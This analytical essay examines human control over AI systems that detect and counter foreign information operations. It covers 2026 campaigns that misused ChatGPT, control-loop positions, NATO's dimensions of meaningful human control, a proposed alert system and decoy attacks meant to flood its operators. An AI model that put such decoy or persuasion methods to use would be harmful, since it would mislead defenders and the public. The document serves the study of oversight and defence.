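# Human-Machine Teaming and Operator Control in Defence Against Information Operations

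## Information operations, human-machine teams and meaningful human control

An information operation is an organised effort, usually by a state or its proxies, to influence what a population or its decision-makers believe and do. Governments, armed forces and technology companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find these operations and help respond to them. This software can miss an operation or wrongly flag ordinary citizens as part of one. Many researchers and officials therefore propose pairing it with human operators who keep control of the important decisions. An operator is a person who works with an AI system and has authority over one or more of its steps. An analyst is an operator whose task is to interpret evidence.

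European institutions mostly speak of foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2021), proposed defining it as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour by state or non-state actors that threatens values, procedures and political processes. The actors include proxies that a state secretly finances and controls. EUvsDisinfo, an EEAS project, uses "disinformation" only for false or misleading content that someone shares knowingly, whereas work on FIMI starts from observed behaviour. FIMI can therefore include a true story that a hidden network of fake accounts pushes at voters, but not a false one that a citizen posts in good faith. Defenders do not have to rule on the truth of every claim, but the conduct they face is mostly legal and often looks like ordinary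 campaigning, since real activists also coordinate and post the same text on the same evening.

### Two campaigns from 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, searches for covert operations among its users. On 8 October 2026 it described two of them in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It called the Russian one Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, an invented persona who supposedly led a Latin American think tank, the Social Research Center. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, the think tank's real employees interviewed regional experts and wrote reports without knowing that they worked for Russians. The operation aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but it also meddled in the politics of Argentina and Bolivia. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, recounts that during protests in Bolivia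 in May, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee who claimed that the government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz. The government denied the claim.

The longest chain of effects began in Peru. The operatives wrote that they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish news story followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera (KJZZ, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

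In the Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and pitched the articles to editors by email. About a dozen small and medium outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated social media comments in bulk, which drew likes and replies in single or double digits, many from the operation's own accounts.

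OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Brookings Breakout Scale, which measures impact from 1 to 6. Few rise above 2. Dark Clark received a 5, the first that OpenAI had given to an operation it disrupted. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports separate Iranian scores of 4 for the articles and 2 for the comments. These ratings deserve some caution because much of the evidence consists of reports that the operatives wrote to impress their superiors, and OpenAI could not corroborate all the claims in them. The Russians had asked the model to find incidents for which they could take credit, and the Iranians inflated their social media figures with a deceptive calculation. The Bolivian denial, the politician's remark in Poland and the published articles provide firmer evidence from outside those reports.

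The Russian and Iranian groups used techniques that largely resembled those from before generative AI. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write up their work. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told the American public broadcaster NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the Iranians gained more from AI because it gave them fluent, authentic-looking prose that legitimate outlets would print. He said a similar operation would have struggled to produce such prose a few years earlier.

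The activities that had an impact were also harder for a defender to detect. A tool that looks for groups of fake accounts might well have caught the mass comments, which achieved almost nothing. It would have had much less to work with in a think tank with sincere staff, or in articles that real editors had accepted. OpenAI could see what was behind both because it had the operators' own prompts, which a foreign ministry or military headquarters does not normally have.

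The EEAS's fourth annual threat report (EEAS, 2026) counted 540 FIMI incidents in 2025, across 10,500 websites and social media channels. One in four involved AI tools. The report attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. Because the EEAS does not monitor every region or language, the count is a minimum, and the percentages describe only the activity it monitored.

### Detecting, interpreting, attributing, responding

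Defence against an information operation involves four tasks. The first is detection, which means noticing that something organised may be under way. Software collects and translates posts, compares their wording, images and timing, and groups accounts that behave alike. Signs that a machine wrote the text are a weaker clue than these patterns. In 2024 Naushad UzZaman, chief technology officer of Blackbird.AI, said in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* that no reliable detector of generated text existed and that the available ones produced many false alarms. Even a perfect detector would give little evidence of an operation, because many honest people now write with AI.

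Interpreting means working out what the detected activity is. EU DisinfoLab's *Incident qualification* (2026), a checklist for analysts, opens with the question "Is this FIMI?" and directs the analyst first to the foreign component and its role. At this stage, AI can summarise thousands of posts and label the methods in them. Analysts commonly take the labels from the DISARM framework, an open catalogue of influence campaign tactics and techniques, so that teams can compare cases. They then look for connections. The EEAS defines an incident as a single deceptive action with an objective, and a campaign as a coherent set of incidents with a common aim. An information manipulation set is a collection of behaviours, tools and resources that presumably comes from one actor, whom the analyst may not yet be able to name.

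Attribution means judging who is behind an operation. The judgement can be technical, based on evidence such as domain registrations and account locations, or political, when a government decides to name another state. AI can match a new case against old ones. The evidence supports much firmer conclusions in some cases than in others. OpenAI inferred that the Russian group controlled the Social Research Center because the group's operatives discussed wage scales, hiring and dismissals. The company also noticed they asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more than about any other Russian organisation. But it did not name a Russian agency, and it said only that the Iranian accounts resembled a commercial firm working for hire.

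Responses to an information operation include asking a platform to remove accounts, exposing the operation publicly, publishing counter-messages, imposing sanctions and opening a criminal investigation. Staying silent is sometimes the right response, because a denial can spread a rumour to people who had never heard it. AI can draft and translate a reply, rank the options and, with the right permissions, send a removal request without waiting for human approval.

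Mistakes do more harm at later stages of the process. A false alarm in detection wastes an hour of an analyst's time, while a mistake in attribution can cause a diplomatic quarrel, and one in response can silence citizens who did nothing wrong. Early mistakes also carry over into later stages, because an official deciding whether to accuse a foreign government sees the accounts that software selected and the summary that software wrote, but seldom the raw posts.

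### Teaming and the control loop

Decision-support software supplies information or recommendations and leaves every decision to a person. In human-machine teaming, people and AI systems share a task, exchange information and divide the work between them, sometimes shifting the division as conditions change. Boardman and McNeish, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, write in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that designers allocate functions "between human and AI agents as required". The machine may finish some steps alone. For example, an analyst might examine every suspicious group of accounts in a quiet month and let the software dismiss the weak cases during an election. Decision support makes it clear, at least formally, who decides, but in a team this has to be established for each step and may change from week to week. Although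 the machine is called a team member, only the humans can be held accountable for what the team does.

The human's place is usually described in terms of a control loop. In a hypothetical case, a ministry's monitoring system flags a cluster of 300 accounts three days before an election. The accounts have all shared the same audio clip, in which a supposed official says that the capital's water will be cut off. The system can refer the accounts to the social media platform for removal.

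If the operator is in the loop, the referral waits until an analyst approves it. If the operator is on the loop, the system sends the referral after, say, thirty minutes unless an analyst watching the queue stops it. If the operator is out of the loop, the system refers clusters as it finds them and nobody can intervene while it runs, though people can still set its thresholds beforehand and read its log afterwards. The operator's position can differ from step to step, so the same ministry could keep operators out of the loop for detection and on the loop for referral, and require a minister's signature before anyone names a foreign state.

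An analyst's control depends on workload and tools as well as position, so the three positions do not form a scale from most control to least. An analyst in the loop who faces two hundred clusters in a shift may approve them unread (rubber-stamping), while a colleague on the loop with five clusters and good tools may stop the bad ones. Boardman and McNeish warn that the loop picture oversimplifies a more complex set of relationships. They also list conditions under which live supervision fails: an adversary cuts communications, the response must come too fast, there are more systems than people to watch them, or the information exceeds what a person can process. In those cases control has to come earlier, through limits that people set in advance on where, when and how the system may act. Speed and volume are the obvious pressures in the election example. Some prior limits would work there,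 such as a rule that the system may never refer a registered news outlet, but they suit the rest of the task badly because whoever writes the rules cannot foresee what the next rumour will be about.

### From autonomous weapons to information warfare

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’* (News, 2026) describes these as weapons that, once activated by a person, select and attack targets without further approval, so the person may not know exactly what they will strike or when. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, popularised the phrase to name what such weapons threaten to remove. A group of government experts took up the question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, and control became a central theme of its talks in Geneva.

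The experts' draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), uses a different formula, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states interpret differently. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a civil society bulletin on the talks, the chair asked whether the formula allows indirect control, which people exercise before the weapon selects its target. Turkey answered, in a UN transcript from September 2026, that such wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase. Another UN transcript records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In November the treaty's members extended the talks for two years without committing to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

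By then NATO researchers had applied the idea to information warfare. In 2024 the alliance's Science and Technology Organization (STO) held a symposium on the subject, HFM-377, with 180 participants from 28 countries. Its executive summary, *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, describes fear of killer robots as a perceived problem and the speed and complexity of modern warfare as the real ones. It treats human control as a practical necessity for interpreting data and coordinating military effects. Participants wanted states to treat access to social media data as a security matter, because nobody can discover an operation in data they cannot see. They also held that an influence operation's effects matter more than whether its content is true.

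That last position fits the conduct-based European definition, and it makes the operator's job harder. An operator can check whether a recording is fake, but can only forecast whether it will change how people vote, and may never learn if the forecast was right. A person can also approve or reject a strike at a single moment, whereas defence against an information campaign requires many small judgements about grouping, labelling and wording, few of which look important at the time. The symposium closed with a call for robust ways to measure meaningful human control, which suggests that its participants thought these were still lacking.

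### Six dimensions of control

An earlier NATO exploratory team drew up a list of six dimensions of control, which Boardman and McNeish presented at the symposium. The list is the closest thing to a tool for measuring control. A person can have each dimension to a greater or lesser degree. The cluster of 300 accounts illustrates what the dimensions involve.

Freedom of choice is how freely the user can choose among all the available courses of action. A designer who gives the analyst only the options "refer" and "dismiss" has already made part of the decision, because the analyst cannot refer forty accounts and leave the rest, ask the water company for a statement, or wait an hour to see whether the clip spreads.

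The ability to affect the system is a separate matter, and means that the user has functions that change what the system does, either live or through limits set beforehand. Here the analyst would need to be able to halt the referral, remove accounts that the software grouped wrongly, and raise the threshold so that the same error does not recur. Being able only to add a comment to the file would not give the analyst control.

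An operator needs time to take in the information, decide, and act on the decision. Thirty minutes for 300 accounts leaves six seconds for each. Sampling the accounts would help, as would evidence that applies to the whole cluster. A second alert in the same half hour would undo much of that gain.

Situation understanding means having an accurate enough picture of events to make an informed choice. An operator may need to know whether the taps ran dry in some districts last week, whether a protest is under way, or whether, say, half of the 300 accounts belong to worried residents who passed the clip to their neighbours. These facts may be missing from the data the system collected, and they are the main thing a person with local knowledge can add.

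Understanding the system means knowing where it is currently getting its information, how good that information is, and why it recommends what it does. The analyst should know whether the software grouped the accounts by posting time, by shared wording, or merely because they all posted one popular clip, which is weak evidence of coordination. The analyst should also know if the feed from one platform failed that morning.

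The final dimension is the ability to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances, including when the information environment changes. An experienced analyst may have learned that the software tends to flag emigrant communities, whose members often repost the same appeal, or that it performs poorly on speech in a minority language. Prediction matters most against an opponent who studies the system and feeds it misleading material.

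The dimensions depend on one another. A full explanation of the grouping improves understanding of the system but uses up time, and more choices help little if the analyst has no picture of the situation. NATO's researchers later condensed the list into a working description, in essence that people can make informed choices early enough to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not. Neither version contains a threshold. Three of the six descriptions rely on the word "sufficient", but they do not specify whether six seconds an account is sufficient or how much time could make up for a poor explanation. An auditor can use the list to find where control is weak, but not to certify that there is enough of it.

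### Nominal control and the dispute over the term

When most of the dimensions are missing, control is only nominal. A person has a place in the process, largely to satisfy a policy, but has little or no power over the outcome. Suppose the ministry's rules require a human signature on every referral, and the analyst on duty has six seconds per account, two buttons and no explanation. The analyst will sign, and if the platform then removes the accounts of 150 residents, an inquiry will find the analyst's name on the form. Boardman and McNeish connect this with the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for a failure they could not have prevented, which protects those who designed, bought or ordered the system. Such an arrangement can be worse than open automation because it hides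 from everyone else that nobody is checking.

Writing a law that requires meaningful human control and forbids the nominal kind is difficult because the term has no agreed definition, for weapons or for any other military AI. Terms in the literature include human participation, involvement, supervision, validation, judgement and agency, qualified by adjectives such as "appropriate", "sufficient" and "substantive". The legal scholar Kwik, whom Boardman and McNeish cite, considers "meaningful human control" a poor tool for policy or law because it is ambiguous and lacks a unifying theory, and several states in the Geneva talks have voiced the same concern. The objection has force because a commander or an agency has to know in advance what would break a rule, and two honest officials could disagree about whether the half-hour window in the election example meets the standard.

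Campaigners draw a different conclusion. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that responsibility and accountability require meaningful human control, and that users' functional understanding of a system is a key component of that control. It urges states to base binding rules on the relevant parts of the draft text. Courts can define an open standard such as "reasonable care" case by case, but only when cases reach them with a record of what the operator saw and could have done. Much of the work against foreign influence is secret, and people whose posts disappear may never learn that a government asked for the removal.

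The proposals to govern this kind of AI through human operators nonetheless share the ambitious claim that a suitably placed and equipped human makes the AI safe, lawful, accountable and harder to deceive. The first three parts of this claim come from the weapons debate, where the usual reasons for human control are legal compliance, ethical acceptability, and safe and efficient operations. "Suitably placed" refers to the steps at which the person can intervene, and "equipped" to something like the six dimensions. For the AI to be safe, the operator has to catch its errors before they do harm. For it to be lawful, someone has to apply rules on speech and privacy that the software does not reliably apply by itself. Accountability requires a person who could have acted otherwise.

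The fourth part matters especially in information operations because the adversary writes the material that the system processes. A hostile service could stage a decoy attack, in which activity made to look like an influence campaign triggers false alarms in a warning system. These alarms could exhaust the analysts or provoke a government into censoring its own citizens. An experienced person might notice what the software missed, but whether they would is an empirical question, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other available evidence, makes it less likely. One part can also be met without another. An operator who approves every referral on time may keep the ministry within its written rules without stopping any errors.

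## A proposed NATO warning system for disinformation campaigns

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare*, Kosack and Krüger (2025) of the German Aerospace Center propose a Disinformation Monitoring and Alert System (DMAS), which would warn political and military leaders in NATO countries of a disinformation campaign early enough to prepare for it. The design is based on the idea that a human operator makes an AI system harder to deceive. The proposal, presented at NATO's 2024 symposium on information warfare, adapts an idea that Cao and colleagues published with NATO in 2021. The DMAS is only a concept, and the paper reports no prototype, test data or trial with operators. But the paper specifies which steps the software should run alone and which need a person, and evidence from real campaigns and newer AI models is relevant to that division.

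### From a flagged post to an alert

In the first step, software searches social media, broadcasts and other sources for content that looks false. Fake-news and deepfake detectors tag suspicious articles, posts, images and videos on chosen subjects, such as an election or a war. The software does not yet assess whether anyone meant to deceive or whether the people sharing the content are organised. It then collects background data on the tagged items, including the times they were shared and the usernames and locations of the accounts that shared them.

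In the third step, pattern recognition, the software compares the data with a predefined pattern of a disinformation campaign, which combines a subject with details of timing, accounts and possible links to hostile governments. The pattern might, for example, require newly created accounts that share each other's posts about a candidate shortly before a vote. The operator then decides whether the match amounts to a campaign. If it does not, the cycle starts again without an alert. If it does, the system automatically alerts leaders, and people outside the DMAS choose the response, which could range from public debunking to legal action.

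Kosack and Krüger let the software run the first two steps by itself because human teams could not review so much material in time to prevent a campaign's effects. They say this poses no risk to the system's security or reliability, which seems too optimistic because the operator never sees anything the first step misses. The first step also looks for falsehood rather than manipulative conduct, so it would probably not have tagged the work of Dark Clark's think tank.

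The paper also suggests that the software could forward tagged items to social media platforms for early deletion. This feature is optional, and each platform would decide for itself whether to delete them. Still, the software would forward items before an operator had seen anything, so a platform could delete a citizen's post because of a wrong tag without the DMAS ever raising an alert.

### Human control as a security measure

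The operator has authority over both pattern recognition and the decision, and is in the loop for both. Kosack and Krüger argue mainly that this authority protects the system against attack, as well as serving the usual ethical purposes. They call the assurance of responsibility and morality "more of a by-product" in such a system. They expect the operator to make up for two weaknesses they consider inherent in how AI works.

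One risk is a decoy attack, in which an attacker imitates the pattern the system looks for in order to trigger false alerts. Enough of these would hide the real alerts or lead officials to ignore the system. The attacker needs only a rough idea of the pattern, though early attempts might fail without the exact one. Parts of the pattern, such as the location of accounts and how often they interact, seldom change, and generative AI makes the content cheap to produce. Kosack and Krüger think a decoy would most likely cost less than a real campaign. They do not discuss how the attacker would find out whether a decoy had worked. Alerts are internal, but a public warning or a wave of account removals would reveal one.

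The other weakness is regional blind spots. Tuning the software to the countries, languages and accounts behind most known campaigns is sensible, but it makes campaigns from elsewhere easier to miss. Training data also becomes outdated, so the software would be less reliable at interpreting a sudden event, such as a leader's death or a stock market crash, than a war that has gone on for years.

The operator can reject a decoy because they have authority over the decision. They also have authority over pattern recognition, so they can point the software at a neglected region or subject and restart the process. Kosack and Krüger describe this as collaboration, in which the operator and the software exchange information and reassign tasks as they work.

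Under the proposal, the operator needs long experience in international relations and current politics, knowledge of the likely adversaries and of the subjects that disinformation usually exploits, and daily briefings on new events. The operator must also know exactly what the system can and cannot do, and must resist both rubber-stamping and automation bias. According to the paper, displaying a probability beside each result does not cure automation bias, because the number can itself be misleading. The paper does not specify how many such experts NATO would need or how long each should spend on an alert, though rubber-stamping depends largely on that.

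### How many alerts a team can check

The following figures are invented to illustrate the operators' workload. Suppose that the software examines 10,000 clusters of accounts a day, of which 100 (1%) belong to real campaigns. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 95% of the real clusters and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The operators therefore receive 590 provisional alerts a day, 95 of them real and 495 false. About five in six alerts are false, even with a good detector, because harmless clusters outnumber real ones by 99 to 1.

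Checking the alerts at six minutes each takes 59 hours, a full day's work for about eight people. Suppose an attacker then adds 1,000 decoys that all match the pattern, while staffing stays the same.

| | Ordinary day | Day with 1,000 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional alerts | 590 | 1,590 |
| Alerts from real campaigns | 95 | 95 |
| Share that are real | 16% | 6% |
| Hours needed at six minutes each | 59 | 159 |
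| Minutes available for each alert | 6 | 2.2 |

The team could keep spending six minutes on each alert and leave 1,000 unread. If it chose the other 590 at random, it would see about 35 of the 95 real clusters. A detector with 99% specificity would cut checking to about 19 hours on an ordinary day, but it would do little about the attack because it would still flag all the decoys, which are designed to match what it detects. Grouping similar alerts would help more, since an operator could dismiss a hundred copies of one decoy together, at least until the attacker started to vary them.

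The two weaknesses also make each other worse. The same people are supposed to check alerts and look for neglected regions, and on a day with 1,590 alerts they have no time for the second task. An attacker could therefore send decoys in one language and run the real campaign in another.

Many of the harmless clusters would consist of citizens who spread a rumour for reasons of their own. In Verfassungsblog's *European Security and the Threat of ‘Cognitive Warfare’* (2024), Henning Lahmann criticises the earlier NATO idea from which the DMAS derives. He doubts that a machine could reliably distinguish such citizens from agents of a foreign state, who often pick up an existing rumour. He writes that Russian operatives exploited the 2023 panic over bedbugs in Paris but presumably did not start it, and he asks at what point it became cognitive warfare. Kosack and Krüger would leave that judgement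 to the operator, but extra minutes would not settle it, because it depends on a definition of cognitive warfare that somebody has to supply beforehand.

### Telling a decoy from a campaign

Kosack and Krüger propose a test of plausibility. The makers of a real campaign attend to the details because it has to persuade people, whereas the makers of a decoy need only match the pattern and can be careless about the rest. The operator should therefore be able to recognise a decoy by its careless details.

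Real campaigns are often careless too. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed AI-enabled influence campaigns for Graphika, a company that investigates them. They found poor grammar, watermarks on AI-generated profile pictures and stiff synthetic presenters. CopyCop, a Russia-linked network that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes left its AI prompts in published articles. An operator who treated sloppiness as the mark of a decoy would have dismissed much of this as harmless. The sample is biased because careless campaigns are easier to catch, and Sadek and Fulde-Hardy accept that sophisticated ones still exist. Even so, carelessness is common enough among real campaigns to make it an unreliable sign of a decoy.

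The makers of a decoy no longer have to choose between quantity and detail. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found that people had trouble telling Reddit conversations written by language models from human ones, even though the researchers had only asked the models to behave like Reddit users and had not given them characters to play. Participants did notice that the artificial users were too polite and agreed with each other too much, but an attacker could probably correct this with a better prompt. The evidence is indirect, because the participants judged threads rather than campaigns and a trained analyst would also have data on the accounts, but it suggests that convincing detail now takes little effort to produce.

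*Five Myths About Influence Operations* (2026) examined 25 million tweets from seven state campaigns and compared five of them with ordinary users. The campaign accounts coordinated between 7 and 70 times more tightly than the real users, even though their language had moved away from the old "troll" style. Coordination is a good sign that somebody has organised the activity. But a decoy would show the same coordination, since that is what the software detects, so analysts cannot tell from it whether the organiser wants to persuade the public or exhaust them.

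The closest real case is Operation Overload, a Russian campaign also known as Matryoshka, which sends fabricated stories directly to fact-checkers. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counts more than 700 emails and nearly 600 pieces of fake content since September 2024. Smirnova and Meyer (2026), in *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen*, documented 141 videos about German elections between 30 June and 28 August 2026, which falsely accused 53 politicians. They believe the campaign also tries to overload journalists and fact-checkers.

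According to SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, Croatian fact-checkers took the first few emails for genuine inquiries, until suspicious attachments and links to Telegram groups appeared. A Serbian colleague noticed that the messages always came in English and relied on words like "scandal" and "shock". The organisations warned each other, and most of the emails then took them little time. People can evidently learn to recognise material sent to waste their effort, but these fact-checkers did so by comparing many messages and sharing what they found, rather than by judging how plausible each one was. They recognised the senders by their repetition, much of which an attacker with a current language model could avoid.

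Operation Overload also does not fit the choice the DMAS operator has to make, because it uses the same videos to try to discredit politicians and distract fact-checkers. Reach may be a more practical test than intention. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) found little sign that real users engaged with the campaign, and X had removed 73% of the posts in the report's sample. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, recommended that researchers report on the operation only if it gained a notable real audience, changed its tactics or yielded data that would help others detect it. A DMAS operator could apply a similar rule without knowing what the attacker wanted. However, this would delay warnings, because an audience becomes visible only after the material has spread, and the system is supposed to warn people before that.

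### Live search and the operator's knowledge of events

Kosack and Krüger give the operator daily briefings because they believe that people can update their knowledge much faster than an AI system can. That was fair for a model that relies on its training data, but not for one that can search the web. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reports. Four of the chatbots answered more than 90% correctly. The best systems lost 11–13% when they had to answer without options, which is still strong for news that was hours old. An analyst with a daily briefing could not follow as many events in six languages.

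The study also found that chatbots were less accurate in Hindi (79%) than in the other languages (89–91%), and that when answering Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Live search thus reintroduces the weakness that the DMAS operator is supposed to correct. Accuracy dropped much further when the researchers changed a detail so that the question assumed something untrue: chatbots that had scored 88–96% fell to between 19% and 70%. A decoy resembles such a question because it can lead the software to assume that there is a campaign and start working out who is behind it.

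*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harder questions about facts that change quickly. The best model, GPT-5.4 with web search, answered 70% correctly. Leading models often found the right evidence but were then misled by outdated or conflicting pages, whereas Suzgun and colleagues traced more than 70% of errors to the search. The questions probably account for the difference. A model can easily confirm a detail from a BBC report once it has found the report, but experts had refined some of Hu and colleagues' questions until leading models failed them. Questions about news that a hostile service is trying to distort are probably more like the harder set.

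NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots answered 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. On average, they debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. Chatbots would therefore be useful in a warning system, but too unreliable to make the final judgement.

None of these studies gave the same questions to trained analysts, so they do not show that a person would have done better, but they do undermine the argument from speed. The operator's remaining advantage is access to facts not yet published. With the fake clip about the water supply, for example, the operator could telephone the water company. It would make sense to give the DMAS live search and save the operator's time for cases where the sources conflict or come from a poorly covered region.

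### The "sticking plaster" objection

In *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), from the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), Stuart Nelson of the company Plexal makes the broader criticism that a human check leaves the underlying vulnerability in place. He argues that people may be too slow to supervise more autonomous systems, and that the explanations they receive often come from AI as well, which can hide the flaw they are supposed to find.

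The illustrative figures support his point. Each day the detector dismisses 9,410 clusters, including five real ones that it dismisses wrongly. Checking a random sample of 100 would take ten hours and would find a missed campaign about one day in twenty. The operator's authority over the final decision does not help, because dismissed clusters never reach the operator for a decision.

The best reply is that even a fallible operator is better than none. Nelson calls the human in the loop a temporary and necessary safeguard, and wants it to be part of a wider effort that includes robust design and tests under realistic conditions. Kosack and Krüger also ask for technical protection against fake campaigns and for balanced training data. While those defences remain imperfect, removing the operator would send every false alert straight to political and military leaders. An operator who let through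 a fifth of the false alerts and wrongly rejected a tenth of the real ones would reduce 590 alerts to about 185, of which nearly half would be real. A team could plant its own decoys to measure whether operators could do as well with two minutes per alert.

The metaphor also fits the operator's role in redirecting the pattern recognition better than the role in rejecting false alerts. Redirecting it changes what the software looks for and so treats the cause of a blind spot, while rejecting a false alert leaves the software as it was. To redirect it, the operator has to learn from outside the system where to look, perhaps from an embassy, a local newsroom or an allied service.

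## A Dutch and Australian design for countering manipulation on social media

The DMAS ends with an alert, and other people handle the response. In *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare*, a paper for the same NATO symposium, van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the response. They work at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, and at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. They listed what a defender could do about manipulation on social media, rated the moral risk of each measure, and asked which people should control the AI involved, and how. They did not build any software.

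The lists came from two workshops in Adelaide in May 2024 with ten experts, whose fields included engineering, psychology, sociology, international affairs, AI and ethics. In the first, the experts wrote an attacker's functions on sticky notes and sorted them into a hierarchy, then did the same for the defender. The second workshop dealt with ethics. The experts started from a rumour that had spread in Sydney a month earlier.

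### The Bondi Junction rumour

On 13 April 2024, a man in a psychotic relapse killed six people at a shopping centre in Bondi Junction, according to the Coroners Court of New South Wales' *Bondi Junction Inquest* (2026). Social media users first blamed Muslims, and then many blamed a Jewish university student who had nothing to do with the attack.

Nguyen and Workman (2024), reporters at Australia's public broadcaster ABC, reconstructed how this happened. An account with 37 followers posted the student's name at 6:59 pm, and two other small accounts repeated it within about half an hour. After a British radio presenter blamed an Islamic terrorist at 8:08 pm, dozens of accounts, many of them verified, replied with the student's name. Mentions rose sharply after 11 pm, when Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin influencer in Sydney, published a post that drew more than 400,000 views. He had bought a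 blue tick, which made X show his posts to more people, as the BBC's *Sydney mall attack* explains. At 6:15 the next morning, a national television broadcaster named the student as the killer. By the time police identified the real attacker at 8:38, mentions of the student had risen from 125 to more than 72,000, though many of these came from people trying to debunk the claim.

Van Diggelen and colleagues write that the disinformation had the hallmarks of a well-coordinated operation with a higher strategy behind it. The evidence for this is thin. One researcher inferred that the first account belonged to a propaganda operation because it had few followers, a short history and no clear location, but many ordinary accounts share these traits. The broadcaster blamed human error. An earlier Australian case also gives some reason for caution. After reports of bot-like and troll-like behaviour,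 Weber, Nasim and colleagues studied false stories about arson during the 2019–20 bushfires and found that most of the active accounts were human (*#ArsonEmergency and Australia's "Black Summer"*, 2020). The Bondi Junction case is therefore a better test of how to respond to a harmful rumour of unknown origin than of how to fight a foreign campaign.

Similar rumours have spread since, with more use of AI. After the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025, social media users falsely accused two men and an invented Israeli of being the shooters, as Wise, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) report in *False claims misidentify men as Bondi Beach shooters*. AAP's *Fake hero and AI lies misinformation rife after Bondi* describes fabricated footage of the state's premier giving details about one of the gunmen.

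### Two opposed teams

The design models attack and defence as two human-AI teams with conflicting goals. Each team acts on social media, observes the effects and adjusts. The attackers might post a false story, then check whether users share it, whether people come to believe it, and whether anyone protests in the street. The defenders watch for the same three effects and try to limit the damage. Offline events can also affect what spreads on social media, as when the stabbings set off the rumours.

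Both teams can post, share and like, as any user can, but the defender can also press platforms to change their design, write regulations, or even ban a platform. Using these powers is risky because an attacker may benefit from the backlash if the public considers a new law flawed or a threat to its freedoms. After the Bondi Junction rumour, both of Australia's main political camps supported the government's proposed misinformation laws.

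The defender's functions fall under three headings from the Australian Defence Force. Shaping means preparing before an attack, deterring means threatening the attacker with retaliation, and responding means dealing with an attack under way. Most of the functions are rated on a scale loosely inspired by the EU's AI Act.

| Heading | Function | Risk | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Educate users | Medium | The defender could manipulate the public |
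| Shape | Gather counter-intelligence | Medium | Invasion of citizens' privacy |
| Shape | Regulate who may publish what | Medium | Too much power for the regulator |
| Deter | Counter-attack with influence operations | High | Harm to civilians, disproportionate force |
| Respond | Detect hostile content and accounts | High | Innocent people labelled as offenders |
| Respond | Ban or punish users, take down posts | High | Unjust limits on speech |
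| Respond | Slow the spread, offer another narrative | Medium | Bias against vulnerable groups |
| Respond | Reward good conduct | Medium | Bias in favour of privileged groups |

### Why some measures rank as riskier

The paper rates detection as high-risk because adversaries keep changing their methods to avoid it, which makes mistakes inevitable. According to the paper, biased AI is likely to make these mistakes more often for some racial, religious or minority groups. A wrongly flagged person then loses their account to a ban or their post to a takedown. Slowing a post's spread relies on the same fallible judgement but leaves the post online, and wrongly withholding a reward does less harm than a ban. Education restricts nobody's speech, but it can become manipulation if the sponsor hides, so the paper calls for the defender to be completely open about its identity and intent.

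They recommend starting with slower spread, rewards and education, and using bans and removals only when absolutely necessary. This order is sensible for a single post. However, software has to detect harmful content before anyone can slow its spread, so a defender who chooses this medium-risk measure also takes on the high risk of detection. Only education largely avoids that risk. In the Bondi Junction case, a crude filter that slowed every post with the student's name would also have slowed the two dozen posts in which his father defended him.

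The ratings also reflect how badly a measure hurts one person, but hardly reflect how many people it hurts. Suppose a platform removes 200 posts from 200 people and 5% of the removals are mistakes. Ten people lose a post, and they will probably notice and complain. If the platform instead slows the spread of 50,000 posts, each from a different person, with the same error rate, 2,500 people lose part of their audience, and most will never know. The design requires openness for education, but people need it at least as much when a platform quietly limits their reach.

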